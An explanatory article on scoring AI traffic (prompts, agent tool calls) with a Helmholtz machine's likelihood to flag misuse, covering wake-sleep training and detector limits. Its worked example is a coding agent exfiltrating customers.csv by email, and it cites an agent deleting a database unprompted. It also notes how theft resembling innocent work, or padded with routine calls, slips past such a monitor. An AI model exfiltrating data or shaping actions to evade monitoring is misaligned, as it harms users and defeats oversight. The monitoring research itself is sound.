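# Using a Helmholtz machine's likelihood score to flag misuse and unfamiliar inputs in AI traffic

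## The Helmholtz machine and the job of watching AI traffic

A Helmholtz machine is a pair of neural networks that learns the regular structure of data without labels. The top-down generative model picks hidden causes at random and produces artificial data from them, while the bottom-up recognition network estimates which causes lie behind a given input. *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) introduced the design. It is named after the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz because training minimises a quantity with the same form as the Helmholtz free energy of physics. The usual training method, the wake-sleep algorithm, alternates between real data and the machine's own artificial data. After training, the two networks together give any input a score in bits, which is lower the better the model explains the input.

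That score could serve as an alarm for AI traffic, the stream of prompts, responses, agent actions and tool calls that a deployed AI system handles. A provider might want to catch misuse, meaning harmful use that it forbids, or inputs unlike anything in the training data. A high score could indicate either, but it could also occur when neither is present, which causes much of the difficulty.

Take a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, at work on a company's invoicing program. Someone has asked it to fix a failing test. Over a few minutes its log fills with these tool calls:

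1. read the file with the failing test
2. run the test suite
3. change three lines of the invoicing code
4. run `git bisect`, which searches old versions of a program for the one that introduced a bug
5. open a module in COBOL, from an old system that the company connected last week
6. read `customers.csv`
7. email that file to an address outside the company

Of these, the email should almost certainly reach a human reviewer, along with the file read just before it. Agents routinely read files, and many send email, but *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) gives this same pair, a `read_file` call and then a `send_email` call, as an example of data theft. The `git bisect` command and the COBOL module look stranger, but both are harmless. The definition of an event, the unit that gets one score, also matters, because a detector that scores each call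 separately may miss the theft.

A person can read seven lines of traffic, but large systems produce too much to read by hand. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes a system at the software company Salesforce that reduces 1.8 million agent prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, though the published summary of the talk gives no count of the misuse the system missed. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a two-stage approach to the same problem, in which light statistical models pick out unusual sessions and a slower, more compute-intensive analysis then judges them. A Helmholtz machine would be an alternative to the statistical models in the first stage.

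### Why train on ordinary traffic alone

The obvious alternative is a classifier trained on labelled examples of good and bad use. Such a classifier may do badly on new kinds of misuse, as Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Attackers invent new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), and harmful behaviours appear that aren't in the labelled set. A detector that models only ordinary traffic needs no examples of harm, so it has no built-in bias towards known kinds of harm.

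Misuse and accidents can also happen without any alarming text for a filter for suspicious phrases to match. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* points out that an agent can delete a database by emitting the tool call, without first writing that it is about to do so.

Chen and colleagues had about 206,000 examples per language model that they could treat as safe. A provider's raw logs, however, include any misuse that went unnoticed, and a model trained on them will learn to treat that misuse as ordinary.

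### Rare, out-of-distribution and harmful

A detector of this kind relies on the assumption that misuse looks unusual. That assumption conflates three properties, each of which can occur without the other two.

The `git bisect` command is rare, perhaps one call in ten thousand, but it is harmless and comes from the same developers and the same kind of work as the training logs.

The COBOL module is out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs can be common. A month after the company connects the old system, COBOL might make up a third of the traffic, and it would still be out-of-distribution because the logs used to train the detector contained none.

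Traffic can be harmful without being rare or out-of-distribution. Suppose users have long asked the agent to collect strangers' home addresses from social media, which the provider forbids. If such requests appear hundreds of times a day, in both the training logs and current traffic, the detector should give them a low anomaly score.

Chen and colleagues measured how often their detector flagged inputs that were unfamiliar but harmless. They set its threshold to flag 5% of safe inputs of a familiar kind, then gave it harmless inputs from two new domains, sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. It flagged between 12% and 92% of these, depending on the underlying language model. A correction reduced the figure to 4.1% or less, but it needed labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, and the method was supposed to work without such labels. Because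 the labeled harmless data came from the same two domains, the problem could return with a third.

Unusual activity can also be harmless in ordinary computer security. The security company Sophos reported in 2025 that it had used anomaly detection to find unusual but benign command lines, rather than malicious ones, and trained a classifier on them. The commands labeled benign in training data are usually frequent and simple, so classifiers are prone to mistake complicated harmless commands for attacks.

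### Hidden causes

The generative model contains hidden units, which are unobserved variables that stand for causes of the data. In the simplest version, each unit is either on or off. For the coding agent, one unit might come to stand for "fixing a failing test" and another for "preparing a report for a customer". If units acquire such meanings, it is because the meanings help the model account for which calls occur together, not because anyone assigned them.

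Frey, Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *A simple algorithm that discovers efficient perceptual codes*, showed this on artificial pictures. Each picture had 256 pixels and contained only horizontal or only vertical bars, with random noise added. Their machine had 36 hidden units in a middle layer and 4 more above. After training, 32 of the middle units each stood for one of the 32 possible bars, and one of the top units stood for the orientation. Frey and colleagues allowed only positive connections from the middle layer to the pixels and started most of the middle units in the off state. Without these and other special settings, the network failed to separate horizontal bars from vertical ones. The settings relied on knowing what the causes should look like, and that knowledge isn't available for agent logs.

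The Helmholtz machine uses a recognition network because exact inference is too slow. For a given input, the generative model implies a posterior, which is the exact probability of every combination of hidden causes. Computing it means summing over all the combinations, and forty on-off units have about 1.1 trillion, a number that doubles with each unit added. The recognition network avoids this sum and produces a quick approximation, Q, in a single pass from the input upward.

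### Why a well-explained event is cheap to describe

The likelihood of an event is the probability that the generative model gives it. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to transmit an event with probability p, so a tool call with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10, and one with probability one in a million takes about 20. *A Tutorial on Helmholtz Machines* (Kirby, 2006) calls the negative logarithm of a probability its "surprise", which is zero for a certain event and infinite for an impossible one. For continuous data, such as the lists of numbers often used to represent text, the likelihood is a probability density instead. Densities can exceed 1, so the surprise can be negative (a density of 4 gives −2 bits), and scores are then meaningful only in comparison with each other.

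Frey and colleagues explain the link between causes and message length with a game in which a sender transmits a picture to a receiver. Sending every pixel separately takes a long message. The message is shorter if the sender names the objects in the picture, the receiver predicts the edges from the objects and the pixels from the edges, and the sender then transmits corrections. An edge adds much to the message only where it differs from the prediction based on the objects.

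The same arithmetic works for the coding agent. Suppose there are sixteen possible tool calls, all equally likely. Each takes 4 bits to encode, so a session of five calls takes 20. Then suppose that nearly all sessions belong to one of eight equally common jobs, and that each expected call within a job has a probability of 1/2. Naming the job takes 3 bits and the five calls take 1 bit each, for a total of 8. If the fifth call in a bug-fixing session is instead an email, with a probability of, say, 1/1,024 in that job, the total rises to 17 bits and the session stands out.

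But if one of the eight jobs is "send a customer their data", reading a file and emailing it are the expected calls, and a theft that consists of those two calls has a description hardly longer than that of honest work. The description gets shorter whenever some innocent cause fits, whether or not it is the true one. A detector can only separate the two cases if the encoding keeps something that differs between them, such as the recipient's address or the task the user set.

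This toy sum counts one explanation per session. The machine's actual score, its free energy, takes account of several explanations at once and also carries the recognition network's error. The measure of that error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Kirby describes as a difference in surprise, averaged under one of the two distributions. Suppose the agent has read `customers.csv`, and the posterior gives 75% to "debugging" and 25% to "writing a report", while the recognition network gives 50% to each. The divergence from Q to the posterior is

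0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits.

The KL divergence from Q to the posterior is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In this example it is 0.21 bits, whereas the divergence from the posterior to Q is 0.19 bits. The event's score includes the 0.21 bits as the recognition gap, so an event can look slightly odd merely because the recognition network approximated the posterior poorly.

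### Measuring a detector

A detector raises an alarm when an event scores above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal events that score above that threshold. If a detector flags 20 of 1,000 normal events, the rate is 2%. At that rate, Salesforce's 1.8 million prompts a day would produce about 36,000 alarms. Staying under 30 alerts a day means flagging fewer than one prompt in 60,000.

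AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random anomalous event scores above a random normal one. Suppose two anomalous sessions score 30 and 12 bits, and three normal ones score 8, 10 and 15. The anomalous session scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most misuse at the low false positive rates that a busy service needs.

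### Direct tests and near relatives

Searches of arXiv and the web up to December 2026 found no test of a Helmholtz machine, or any other model trained with wake-sleep, on prompts, agent actions or tool calls.

The idea of using a Helmholtz machine as a warning system dates back to at least 1997, when George Chapline's *Sentient Networks* proposed connecting physical sensors into one that would warn of danger. In one example, a biological attack, particle detectors and scattered ultraviolet light would each give ambiguous hints, and the hidden units would combine them into a probability that something was wrong. The paper describes an architecture but reports no experiment. Chapline's machine would also learn what sensor readings to expect in an attack, whereas a detector for unknown misuse has only normal data to learn from.

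People have tested the same kind of score with other models. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for log analysis, treats it as an established approach to call a sequence anomalous when a model of normal behaviour predicts it poorly. Nicolas Grislain, a scientist at the monitoring company Datadog, describes a small model named Mambark that predicts the next event in a security log and uses the negative log-likelihood as its anomaly score. By the company's figures, it cuts 10 billion events a day to about 10,000, which an AI agent then investigates. The product is still on trial with a few customers, and it scores security logs rather than AI traffic. Mambark's near-perfect results on several public benchmarks came after extra training for each task, so they are weak evidence for the label-free score.

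Variational autoencoders are closer in architecture. They are successors of the Helmholtz machine that learn by backpropagation instead of wake-sleep. Templin (2023) tested versions with binary hidden units as anomaly detectors on data from commercial flights. Zavrak studied the relevant traffic, agents' tool calls, but used labelled attacks. The results suggest that the choice of inputs would also matter for a Helmholtz machine. AUROC stayed at about 0.64 with only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, but passed 0.89 with the content of arguments and responses.

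Chen and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They fitted several detectors to the internal activations of six language models, using only safe data, and tested them on requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreak attacks. One detector was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a set of bell-shaped clusters and scores an input by its likelihood. This amounts to a generative model with a single hidden cause, the cluster. On the five larger language models, the mixture's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a simple classifier trained with labels.

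The gap widens at the low false positive rates a provider would need. At a 5% false positive rate, the mixture caught between 38% and 73% of the unsafe inputs, while the classifier caught more than 90%. Deep SVDD, a more elaborate detector that trains a neural network to map normal data close to a single point, did far worse. It scored between 0.39 and 0.67 on the same five models, in several cases worse than guessing. Learning a representation from normal data doesn't guarantee a useful score, and a Helmholtz machine also has to learn a representation. Chen and colleagues, whose own method did about as well as the mixture, advise against using unsupervised detectors as standalone replacements for supervised ones.

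## Encoding traffic and training the two networks

A Helmholtz machine takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so whoever builds a detector has to decide before training what counts as one event and which numbers describe it. There is no published test on AI traffic, so the arguments for each encoding come from the mathematics of the model.

### What each encoding throws away

The simplest Helmholtz machine has visible units that are either on or off, which suits tool calls. Each unit can act as a flag. One can record that the call was `send_email`, and another that the recipient's address is outside the company. Any detail without a flag is lost. If a thief hides customer records in an ordinary-looking commit message, the call may set the same flags as a legitimate commit. This loss could be serious, because Zavrak's detector did much better with the content of arguments than with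 metadata alone.

To keep the file read and the email in one event, the builder could score whole sessions, with one flag per tool showing whether it was used. These flags don't record the order of calls or how many times each tool was used, so reading a file before sending an email looks the same as reading it afterwards. A separate block of flags for each position in the session would keep the order, and twenty positions with fifty flags each make 1,000 visible units. But the design doesn't encode that position 4 comes after position 3. Frey and colleagues point out that shuffling the pixels of all their training pictures in the same way would not have changed how well their machine learned. Features of different kinds are therefore easy to mix, because their arrangement doesn't matter, but the machine must learn separately for each pair of positions that a read often comes before an email.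 Models that process calls in sequence avoid this repeated learning.

The equivalent encoding for prompts uses one flag per word in a fixed vocabulary. The flags don't record word order, so "Delete the tests, keep the database" and "delete the database, keep the tests" produce the same vector. Words outside the vocabulary set no flag, so a prompt in an unfamiliar language may produce a nearly empty vector, to which the model could assign a fairly high likelihood.

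Embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text, keep word order to some extent and place paraphrases close together, but they can blur exact details, such as one changed letter in an email address. Their values are also real numbers, which don't fit on-off units. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) uses bell-shaped (Gaussian) output distributions for real-valued data and on-off outputs for binary data, and a Helmholtz machine could do the same. *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Várady, Volpi and colleagues, 2020) keeps on-off units and treats each pixel's grey value as the probability that its unit is on. Embedding values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 could be treated the same way, but an embedding's score would then vary from one random draw of the units to the next.

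A softmax group, a set of units of which exactly one is on, suits tool names because each call has exactly one. With sixteen equally common tools, this encoding takes 4 bits. Sixteen independent flags, each on with probability 1/16, take 4 bits for the flag that is on and another 1.4 for the fifteen that are off, because independent flags also assign probability to calls with no tool or more than one.

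The score is a sum over units, so the number of flags for each aspect of an event also matters. With 2,000 flags for words and four for the recipient, ordinary variation in the words can hide an unusual recipient that adds 10 bits to the score.

### The wake phase

Each unit in the simplest machine is a random switch. It adds its own bias to the weights from the active units that feed it, and turns on with probability

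p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the total. This is the logistic function. A total of 0 gives an even chance, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Suppose the flag "ran the test suite" has a bias of −2 and a weight of +4 from a hidden unit that has come to stand for "fixing a failing test". The flag then comes on 88% of the time when the hidden unit is on, and 12% of the time when it is off.

Connected units in neighbouring layers have two weights between them, a generative weight that runs down and a recognition weight that runs up. The hidden causes of each logged session are unknown. Knowing them would make either set of weights simple to train. Without them, wake-sleep uses each network to supply training examples for the other.

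The wake phase starts from a real event. The recognition network computes a probability for each unit in the first hidden layer, draws its state at random, and repeats this layer by layer to the top. The result is one complete explanation of the event. The generative weights then change so that this explanation would be more likely to produce the event. For a generative weight from an upper unit in state a to a lower unit in state b (each 0 or 1), the change is

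Δw = η · a · (b − p),

where p is the probability that the generative model gave to the lower unit being on, and η is a small learning rate. This is a delta rule, meaning that the change is proportional to the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. With η = 0.1, a session that has "fixing a failing test" on and did run the test suite raises the weight by 0.1 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.012. If the suite didn't run, the weight falls by 0.088. When the upper unit is off, the weight stays as it is. A bias follows the same rule, as if it were a weight from a unit that is always on.

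Averaged over the random choice of explanations, this step goes exactly downhill in free energy.

### The sleep phase

The sleep phase uses no real data. The top hidden units turn on or off according to their biases alone, and the generative weights then determine the probabilities in each layer below. The result at the bottom layer is an artificial event, called a fantasy. A fantasy from the coding agent's model might be a session that reads a file, runs the tests and changes some code. The fantasy's hidden causes are known because the model has just drawn them.

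Now the recognition weights learn to recover those causes. For a recognition weight from a lower unit in state b to an upper unit in state a, the rule is

Δv = η · b · (a − q),

where q is the probability that the recognition network gave to the upper unit being on. If a fantasy has both units on and q was 0.6, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

Frey and colleagues compare this to training a vision program on pictures from a graphics program, where the contents of each picture are already known. A good graphics program could train a vision program, and a good vision program could label real pictures to train a graphics program. Starting with two poor ones and letting them train each other is, in their words, a "leap of faith". They trained their machine for pictures of bars for a million rounds, each with one wake pass and one sleep pass. Each round takes little computation because both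 rules need only the states and probabilities at the two ends of a connection, and no error signal has to be sent back through the layers.

### Why the sleep phase reverses the divergence

Ideally, training would adjust the recognition weights to shrink the recognition gap, the divergence from Q to the posterior. But the gap is an average over explanations drawn from Q, so changing a recognition weight also changes which explanations are drawn, in that layer and in every layer above. This makes estimates of how to adjust the weights very noisy when they come from a few random samples.

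The sleep phase avoids this by drawing the explanations from the generative model, so the recognition weights don't affect the sampling. It then only has to raise the probability that Q gives to the true causes. On average, this reduces the divergence from the posterior to Q, but for fantasies instead of real events, and the score uses the reverse divergence. *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks* (2014) says that this gradient is much easier to estimate, but that the two phases then have no common objective and might not converge. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) adds that wake-sleep is not guaranteed to reach a maximum of the likelihood.

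The direction matters most when more than one cause could explain the same data. Suppose a session includes an email to an outside address. One hidden unit stands for "sending a customer their data" and another for "reporting a bug to a supplier". Either would account for the email, so once one is on, the other isn't needed, which is called explaining away. In this example, the posterior gives 49% to each cause alone, 1% to both and 1% to neither.

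The recognition network can't represent "one or the other" because it draws each unit in a layer independently, given the layer below (a factorial distribution). The sleep phase leads it to 50% for each unit, which makes all four combinations equally likely, so half of its samples contain both causes or neither. The recognition gap is then 1.84 bits. Committing to one cause would reduce the gap to 1.03 bits, but the reversed divergence rules this out because it becomes infinite when Q gives zero probability to a cause that is likely under the posterior. The event therefore scores about 0.8 bits higher than it needs to, for a reason unrelated to how unusual it is.

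The wake phase offsets some of this. Since it lowers the whole free energy, it favours generative models whose posteriors the recognition network can match. In the original 1995 test of wake-sleep on 4 × 4 pixel images of bars, the gap after training was only 0.08 bits. But the wake phase encourages this match only on the training data. An unfamiliar event can have a posterior of a quite different shape, and the sleep phase may never have generated a fantasy that resembled it.

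According to Frey and colleagues, following the reversed divergence almost always reduces the free energy too, provided the weights stay small and the probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. Agent logs may well break these conditions. A flag for `git bisect` that is set once in ten thousand calls needs a probability very near 0, and some calls nearly always occur together. With such data, it is safer to track the free energy of held-out events during training than to assume it falls.

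Várady and colleagues cite a proof that the procedure converges to the maximum likelihood if the sleep phase runs to completion before each wake step and the recognition network is flexible enough to match the generative model. When they tried several sleep steps per round, training needed fewer rounds but took more time overall.

### Early results on handwritten digits

The 1995 tests also covered handwritten digits from US mail, reduced to 8 × 8 black-and-white pixels. The researchers trained ten machines, each on 700 examples of one digit. To classify a new image, they computed its description length under all ten machines and chose the digit whose machine gave the shortest. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.7% for nearest-neighbour matching and at best 5.6% for an ordinary supervised network. The supervised network did worse even though the researchers had used the test data to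 tune it.

The ten machines needed 33.8 bits per image on average, including 3.3 bits to specify which machine was used. A single machine trained on all the digits needed 37.3 bits, and a code based only on how often each pixel is on needed 59.0. So the machines had captured a good deal of structure, and description length could be used to distinguish one kind of image from another. But the classification relied on having a model for every class, and a misuse detector has a model of ordinary traffic only. The 1995 experiments didn't test the equivalent case, which would be using only the machine for the digit 3 to decide whether an image is something other than a 3.

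A year later, Frey, Hinton and Dayan compared the Helmholtz machine with six other methods in *Does the Wake-sleep Algorithm Produce Good Density Estimators?* One was a fully visible belief network, an autoregressive model with no hidden units. It predicts each pixel from the ones before it in a fixed order, using the same logistic function. Another was a mixture model, which assumes that exactly one cause produced each example. The table gives some of the results in bits per example, where lower is better.

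| Data | Mixture model | Helmholtz machine | Fully visible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 37.5 | 39.1 | 35.9 |
| Pairs of digits | 92.7 | 80.4 | 72.9 |
| Synthetic, one cause at a time | 36.7 | 42.7 | 50.9 |
| Synthetic, one layer of causes | 74.0 | 65.2 | 67.8 |
| Synthetic, four layers of causes | 62.6 | 58.5 | 60.6 |

On the real data, the autoregressive network performed clearly better and trained about a hundred times faster. For single digits, it took around a minute, while the Helmholtz machine took two hours, including trying four different sizes. Some of the 3.2-bit difference could come from the recognition gap, because the Helmholtz machine's figure is an upper bound on its true code length, while the autoregressive network's figure is exact.

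The Helmholtz machine did better on data that several hidden causes had produced. Its advantage was 2 to 3 bits, but the test favoured it because the researchers had generated the data with networks of the same type. It also beat the mixture model on this data. This is somewhat relevant to traffic because Chen and colleagues' Gaussian mixture, like that mixture model, allows only one cause at a time, while a session in which the agent fixes a bug and writes to a customer has two.

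When each example had exactly one cause, however, the Helmholtz machine needed 6 bits more than the mixture model. It failed to learn that only one hidden unit should be on. Frey and colleagues suggest building softmax groups into the hidden layers. Such groups would make sense for any hidden variable meant to represent a session's main task.

### Competing with language models

The autoregressive model, which did best on real data in 1996, has since become the standard design, and language models are built this way. A language model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood of the whole text. It has no hidden causes to infer, so there is no recognition gap. Today's language models are also far more capable than the 1996 model, which was a single layer of logistic predictions, and an AI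 provider already runs one.

For the raw text of prompts, a Helmholtz machine on word flags is at a clear disadvantage because it discards word order, takes extra work to train, and competes with a likelihood that takes almost no extra computation to obtain. The case for using it is stronger on mixed features that aren't text, such as permissions, recipients, tool names and times of day, especially if several causes combine. Its hidden units might also help a reviewer by showing which jobs the model had used to explain a session. Even on these features, a small autoregressive network is the obvious baseline, since it is quick to train and gives an exact score.

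### Reweighted wake-sleep

Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, improved the training method by drawing several explanations of each event instead of one. The procedure for a single event x is:

1. Draw K explanations h from the recognition network.
2. Give each the weight P(x, h) / Q(h | x), the probability that the generative model produces the explanation and the event together, divided by the probability of drawing that explanation.
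3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Apply the wake-phase rule for the generative weights to every explanation, each in proportion to its weight.
5. Train the recognition network on the same weighted explanations, on fantasies as before, or on both.

In the session from the previous section, the posterior gives 75% to "debugging" and 25% to "writing a report", while the recognition network gives 50% to each. Suppose K is 2 and each explanation is drawn once. If the generative model gives the two explanations, together with the event, probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001, their weights are 0.006 and 0.002, which step 3 converts to 75% and 25%. Both networks then learn from the correct proportions, even though the recognition network drew the two explanations equally often. The correction improves with more samples. With K = 1 and the recognition network trained only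 on fantasies, the method is ordinary wake-sleep. The average of the weights before step 3 also estimates the event's likelihood.

Step 5 lets the recognition network learn from real events, which matters early in training, when fantasies look little like the data. The step still reduces the divergence from the posterior to Q, so the direction remains reversed.

Reweighting brought large gains on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Bornschein and Bengio report negative log-likelihood per image, where lower is better, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With three hidden layers of 200 units, reweighting lowered it from 101.3 nats under ordinary wake-sleep to 90.1, a reduction of about 16 bits. In a slightly different network, training the recognition weights on fantasies alone gave 93.4 nats, training them on real images gave 92.8, and doing both gave 91.9. Leaving the recognition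 network untrained gave 171.4.

They also replaced the factorial recognition network with one in which each hidden unit depends on the units already drawn in its layer. This network can represent that one or the other of two units is on, but not both. In a model with one hidden layer, the change lowered the loss from 103.1 to 95.0 nats, which suggests that the factorial network's inability to represent explaining away had raised the loss substantially. The new network is slower because a graphics processor must compute the units of a layer one after another instead of all at once.

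A test on text is closer to the task of scoring prompts. On binary data from RCV1, a collection of news stories, Bornschein and Bengio report 46.16 nats with factorial recognition and 46.09 with the more flexible kind. A fully visible network of the type that won in 1996 scored 49.84, so hidden causes saved about 5 bits per document. Three stronger autoregressive models scored 46.10 to 46.66, about the same as the Helmholtz machines. There is no figure for ordinary wake-sleep on this data, so the result doesn't show how much of the saving came from reweighting. The factorial version beat the fully visible network on five of the eight binary datasets in the comparison.

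Várady and colleagues later sped up reweighted wake-sleep by using the natural gradient, which adjusts each update for how strongly the weights affect the model's probabilities. On MNIST, the new method reached a lower loss in less time, although each pass over the data took about 25% longer. All of these results concern likelihood on images and documents, not anomaly detection.

### How variational autoencoders differ

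A variational autoencoder trains its generative and recognition networks together on one objective. This is the free energy, or in the usual terminology its negative, the evidence lower bound. Kingma and Welling made this practical for continuous hidden variables. Their recognition network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each variable, and the variable's value is

z = μ + σ · ε,

where ε is random noise from a standard bell curve. The randomness now sits in ε, outside the network. When μ changes slightly, z does too, so ordinary backpropagation can work out how the recognition weights should change. An on-off unit jumps between 0 and 1, and the same trick doesn't apply to it directly.

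The single objective helps a detector because it trains the recognition network to reduce the same gap that enters the score, on real events and in the right direction. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) cites this consistency as an advantage over wake-sleep. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) observes that wake-sleep nevertheless performs well in practice, although it does not maximise a lower bound.

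The main reason to prefer wake-sleep over a variational autoencoder is that it handles discrete causes without special measures. Whether a session is a bug fix, for example, is more naturally a yes-or-no variable than a point on a scale. Wake-sleep isn't the only option for discrete causes, since Templin's variational autoencoders had binary hidden units. A builder who doesn't need discrete causes would do better to start with a variational autoencoder.

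### Wake-sleep in 2025 and 2026

Many recent papers use the term "wake-sleep" for something other than the algorithm that trains a Helmholtz machine. DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, searches for programs that solve given tasks in its wake phase. In its sleep phases, it collects the parts those programs share into a library and trains a neural network to guide the next search. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes this as inspired by the original algorithm but distinct from it. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies the DreamCoder scheme to descriptions of events, and *Program-Synthesis-Driven Autodesign of Universal Unitary Operators* (2026) applies it to matrix decomposition. Neither paper trains a Helmholtz machine, though both look for short descriptions, as a Helmholtz machine does.

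The original scheme is still used in statistics. In *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time*, Migliorini and Smyth (2025) used it to reconstruct processes that are only partly observed. In the sleep phase, the current model simulates an epidemic and incomplete observations of it, and a neural network learns to infer the hidden course from the observations. In the wake phase, they use weighted reconstructions of the real data to improve the model. They tested the method on a simulated network of 32 individuals, with ten snapshots that each showed only about half of them. From 50 such histories, it estimated the four rates that govern the epidemic with a combined relative error of 0.33, compared with 9.46 for a standard particle filter. On satellite records of wildfires, it had the lowest average error of the four methods compared.

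Inferring a session's purpose from scattered tool calls is a similar problem. Migliorini and Smyth could build in the rule that fire spreads from one burning patch to its neighbours, which made their simulations plausible from the start, but nobody has comparable rules for what an agent does next.

*Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) used reweighted wake-sleep to fine-tune StarCoder2-3B, a language model that writes code, with grammar markers such as "a statement begins here" as hidden variables. The model learns which markers to keep. Across ten programming languages, its average loss on code tokens was 11.6% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. On Python, forcing the model to produce every marker made the loss higher than using none. Discrete hidden causes can therefore improve an autoregressive model, so a builder can combine the two designs. The experiment did not test whether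 the model can pick out unusual code.

Bouayad left out the sleep phase because fantasies from an untrained model can mislead the recognition network, and there was enough real code to train on without artificial examples. A provider with millions of logged sessions is in a similar position. But Bornschein and Bengio got their best results with both kinds of recognition training, so it would be worth training one version with fantasies and one without, and comparing their scores on sessions that neither was trained on.

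## Computing the score of a single event

The score of an event equals its negative log probability under the generative model only if the recognition network assigns the hidden causes the same probabilities that the generative model implies for them given the event.

### From description cost to free energy

Let x be the event and h one complete explanation of it, meaning a state for every hidden unit. Describing the event by way of h costs

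C(x, h) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(x | h) = −log₂ P(x, h).

The first term is the length of the description of the causes, and the second is the length of the description of the event once the receiver knows the causes. Most events have several possible explanations. The recognition network gives each explanation a probability Q(h | x), and the average of C weighted by these probabilities is the expected description length.

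This average is higher than necessary, because a sender who can choose between descriptions can use the choice to carry other information. In an example from 1995, an event has two descriptions of 4 bits each. The sender picks one according to the next bit of an unrelated message that also has to be sent. The receiver sees which description arrived and recovers that bit, so the event itself takes only 3 bits. Adding the probabilities gives the same result, since each description has a probability of 1/16 and an event with a total probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits.

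In general, the saving is the entropy of Q, written H(Q), which is 1 bit for an even choice between two explanations and 0 when Q is certain. Subtracting it gives the free energy:

F(x) = Σ Q(h | x) · C(x, h) − H(Q),

where the sum runs over all explanations. To relate this to the likelihood, write the joint probability P(x, h) as P(x) · P(h | x), the likelihood times the posterior. The likelihood doesn't depend on h, so it comes out of the average, and the remaining terms combine into

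F(x) = −log₂ P(x) + Σ Q(h | x) · log₂ [Q(h | x) / P(h | x)].

The last sum is the recognition gap, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to the posterior. It is never negative, so errors in recognition can make an event look more unusual than the generative model implies, but never less. This holds for the exact average, but an estimate from a few random explanations can be too high or too low.

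### A model with one hidden unit

A very small model illustrates all of these quantities. Its hidden unit represents whether a session is coding or chat, each with probability 50%, and sets the probabilities of three flags.

| Flag | Coding | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Runs tests | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Calls an outside address | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The event (1,1,0) is a session that reads a file and runs tests but makes no outside call. Its joint probability with coding is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.3564, and with chat it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0024. The likelihood is the sum, 0.3588, or 1.48 bits. With exact recognition, the same calculation gives the following scores for every possible event.

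| Event (file, tests, outside call) | Probability with coding | Probability with chat | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0.0099 | 0.4061 | 1.27 |
| (1,1,0) | 0.3564 | 0.0024 | 1.48 |
| (1,0,0) | 0.0891 | 0.0451 | 2.90 |
| (0,1,0) | 0.0396 | 0.0214 | 4.04 |
| (0,0,1) | 0.0001 | 0.0214 | 5.54 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.0036 | 0.0001 | 8.07 |
| (1,0,1) | 0.0009 | 0.0024 | 8.25 |
| (0,1,1) | 0.0004 | 0.0011 | 9.36 |

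Adding an outside call to an ordinary coding session raises its score from 1.48 to 8.07 bits. The event (1,0,1), a file read and an outside call, matches the data theft from the first section and scores 8.25 bits. A thief who also ran the test suite would lower the score by only 0.18 bits.

A session in which no action has a flag produces the empty event (0,0,0), which has the lowest score. Large trained models also tend to give simple inputs low scores, for reasons the next section covers.

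### How poor recognition changes the score

For the event (1,1,1), the exact posterior assigns 96.6% to coding. Suppose the recognition network instead assigns 50% to each cause. Describing the event takes 8.12 bits if the cause is coding and 12.97 bits if it is chat, for an average of 10.54 bits. Subtracting 1 bit for the entropy of the network's distribution leaves a free energy of 9.54 bits, of which 1.47 bits are the recognition gap.

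Harmless events can have larger gaps. If the network assigns probability 1 to chat for the ordinary session (1,1,0), that session scores 8.72 bits, more than the 8.07 bits that (1,1,1) scores with exact recognition. A threshold of 8.5 bits would then flag the ordinary session and miss the suspicious one.

Gaps of this size occur in trained machines. For ordinary wake-sleep on the MNIST digits, Bornschein and Bengio report both the free energy and a much closer estimate of the negative log-likelihood. With one hidden layer of 200 units, these are 120.7 and 116.3 nats, so the average recognition gap is about 6.3 bits per image. With two and three layers, it is about 3.6 and 4.5 bits. The gap causes trouble when it varies between events, since a constant gap would raise every score equally and do no harm.

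*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divides the gap into two parts. One part remains even with the best Q in the chosen family of distributions. The factorial family, for example, can't represent explaining away. The other part, the amortisation gap, arises because a single network computes Q for every input and misses the best Q for many of them. The two parts were about equal on MNIST, but the amortisation gap was much larger on CIFAR, a set of colour photographs. A larger recognition network reduced mainly the amortisation gap.

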